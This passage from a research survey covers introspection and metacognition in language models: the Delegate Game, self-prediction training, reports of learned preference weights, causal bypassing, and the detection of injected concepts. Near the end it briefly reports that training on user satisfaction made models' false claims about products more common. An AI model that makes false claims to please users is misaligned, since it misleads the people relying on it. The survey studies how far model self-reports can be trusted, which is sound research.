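*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on their uncertainty, without using self-reports. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how often a teammate answered similar questions correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could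 compare its decisions with its earlier answers.

A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard. To control for this, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing what other variables predict. The controls included subject, answer type, human difficulty ratings where available, question length and the question's share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return token probabilities, he also had them estimate how many college-educated people would know the answer.

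Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. The relationship with the entropy of the model's earlier answer was stronger, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is the better measure here because a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no uncertainty to detect. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current ones may do better still.

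These correlations may understate the models' self-knowledge, because some models delegated few questions. If a model would get half the questions right but answers 80% of them itself, the correlation between correctness and its decisions can't exceed 0.5, even if it delegates only questions it would get wrong. The correlations could also overstate self-knowledge. The controls cover features people can see and the model's guess about human knowledge, but some questions are hard for language models in general for less visible reasons. Controlling for other models' entropy on the same questions would help separate self-knowledge from knowledge of what is hard for such models.

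The surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the internal measures did, and models sometimes misused them. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

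### Predicting behaviour and reporting decision weights

For reports about a model's own behaviour, researchers can get correct labels by running the model. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to answer questions such as whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even number, without writing the reply first. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 33% to 49%. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first, as Song and colleagues' test would later require. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

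When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, the model's predictions about itself changed to match, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised record. But training didn't improve its predictions about longer outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data or design, not because it introspects. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then read off the property it was asked about. That would give the model real access to its own behaviour, but not to the reasons for it.

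Plunkett and colleagues tested reports that are closer to a model's reasons for its choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as which flat Macbeth would prefer. Each character had five randomly chosen weights, for example on ceiling height, and the training data showed the choices but never the weights. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in a separate prompt how heavily it weighed each attribute. They then trained the models to report the weights for some characters and tested their reports for the others.

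| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Characters without taught preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the accuracy for the taught preferences, because the weights were random and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights. Common sense is a more plausible explanation for the last two rows. A model's ideas about what Jean Valjean would like in a breakfast cereal could shape both its choices and its reports, without the reports drawing on the decision process. Comparing the reports with those from a different model would show how much of the agreement comes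 from shared common sense.

Training on choices may also have taught the model to describe the weights separately from using them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, where an intervention changes both the internal state and the report, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Something similar would happen in confidence training if the model learned to base its reports on a substitute for its uncertainty, such as the topic of the question.

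In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices but never on reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The information about preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this allowed the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it.

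An experiment with the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model reported its preferences poorly when researchers trained all its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. A poor report can therefore reflect where the model stores the information, and training that doesn't target the report can still improve it.

Atkinson and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the fine-tuned weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but only one reported accurately. On a scale where 1 means the same parts matter equally for both tasks, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. They also tested how well the parts that mattered most for one task could reproduce the fine-tuning's effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12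 times fewer of these parts than the inaccurate ones to reproduce the same share of the effect.

The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method doesn't yet work for judging a single model. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, whose reports are right but have a different cause from its choices.

### Detecting changes to hidden states

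To test a model's reports against a known internal state, Lindsey computed a direction for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed one before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. It also described some injected thoughts as "overly intense", but the experiment provided no way to check such descriptions.

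The injected vector has nothing to do with the idea of injection, so Morris and Plunkett at first thought this experiment ruled out causal bypassing. A commenter pointed out that a vector for "ocean" might push the model toward mentioning the ocean, and saying yes would give it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%, which makes this explanation less likely.

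Later experiments on open models found simpler explanations for some successes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that in small models, an injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question. Singh and colleagues added trials that prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections too, and couldn't reliably tell prompts and injections apart when offered both options. The models may have detected that something was unusual, but not that someone had changed their hidden states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly found that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content.

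Training can make detection much more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and named 71.2% of concepts absent from the training data. But training with known injections could teach a model a specialised detector that doesn't help it describe its ordinary states.

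To avoid the bias towards "yes", Hahami and colleagues had models say which of several sentences the researchers had altered. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a version with nine sentences to compare the reports of OLMo 3 32B with a linear probe during pretraining:

| Correct sentence identified (chance is 11.1%) | Probe | Model's answer |
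|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could already read almost all of the information early in pretraining, and from then on the main improvement was in the model's report. This is consistent with a stronger readout but doesn't prove it, because pretraining also taught the model to understand the question, and the model may not use the features the probe reads. The injections were also four times the typical size of the activations. Even before pretraining, when the weights were random, the probe identified the right sentence 37.2% of the time, so reporting these injections doesn't require a general ability to inspect internal states.

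### What carries over from confidence

Studies of other self-reports also have trouble ruling out substitutes for the internal signal. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, just as a small text encoder could predict Llama's errors from the question alone. To show that a model reports its internal state, researchers therefore need to compare its reports with what can be predicted from the input alone. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports relied on information that merely correlated with the internal signal. Training on interventions that changed the signal itself reduced this reliance. Researchers could apply the same method to confidence reports by steering a model's internal uncertainty during training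 and rewarding reports that follow it.

Better confidence reports give little reason to trust a model's account of its motives. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth found that training a model to rate its confidence didn't make it better overall at choosing which of two questions it would answer correctly. Reporting motives is much further from the training task than making that choice.

Other lessons apply only when each answer can be scored as right or wrong, as the Brier penalty requires. Reports about motives can't be scored this way. A person or another model would have to judge them, and training would then reward whatever the judge finds convincing. In *Machine Bullshit*, training on user satisfaction made false claims about products much more common, but the researchers could at least check those claims against the information the model had.

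Researchers can check a model's reports against a known answer by giving it a preference or injecting a concept, but then they are testing states they put there. In 2023, Perez and Long proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the models would also become more accurate on questions researchers can't check. Plunkett and colleagues found that training also improved reports about preferences they hadn't taught the model. This is encouraging, but those reports were still about how much weight the model gave different factors when choosing between two options. Comșa and Shanahan worry that such training could produce a "mysterious" ability whose causes nobody can trace. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report behaviours they have learned, but leaves open whether the result is introspection in the strict sense.

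Atkinson and colleagues' method may also work for other self-reports, because it compares the causes of a report with the causes of a decision without checking what the report says. Confidence reports would be a good way to try it on a less artificial task. Researchers could measure how much the components that drive a model's stated confidence overlap with those that drive its decisions to abstain, then use the answer key to see whether higher overlap goes with better reports. To test reports about motives, they would need a decision that the motive is known to affect. They would need a similar decision to test reports about experience, but nobody has agreed on what it would be.
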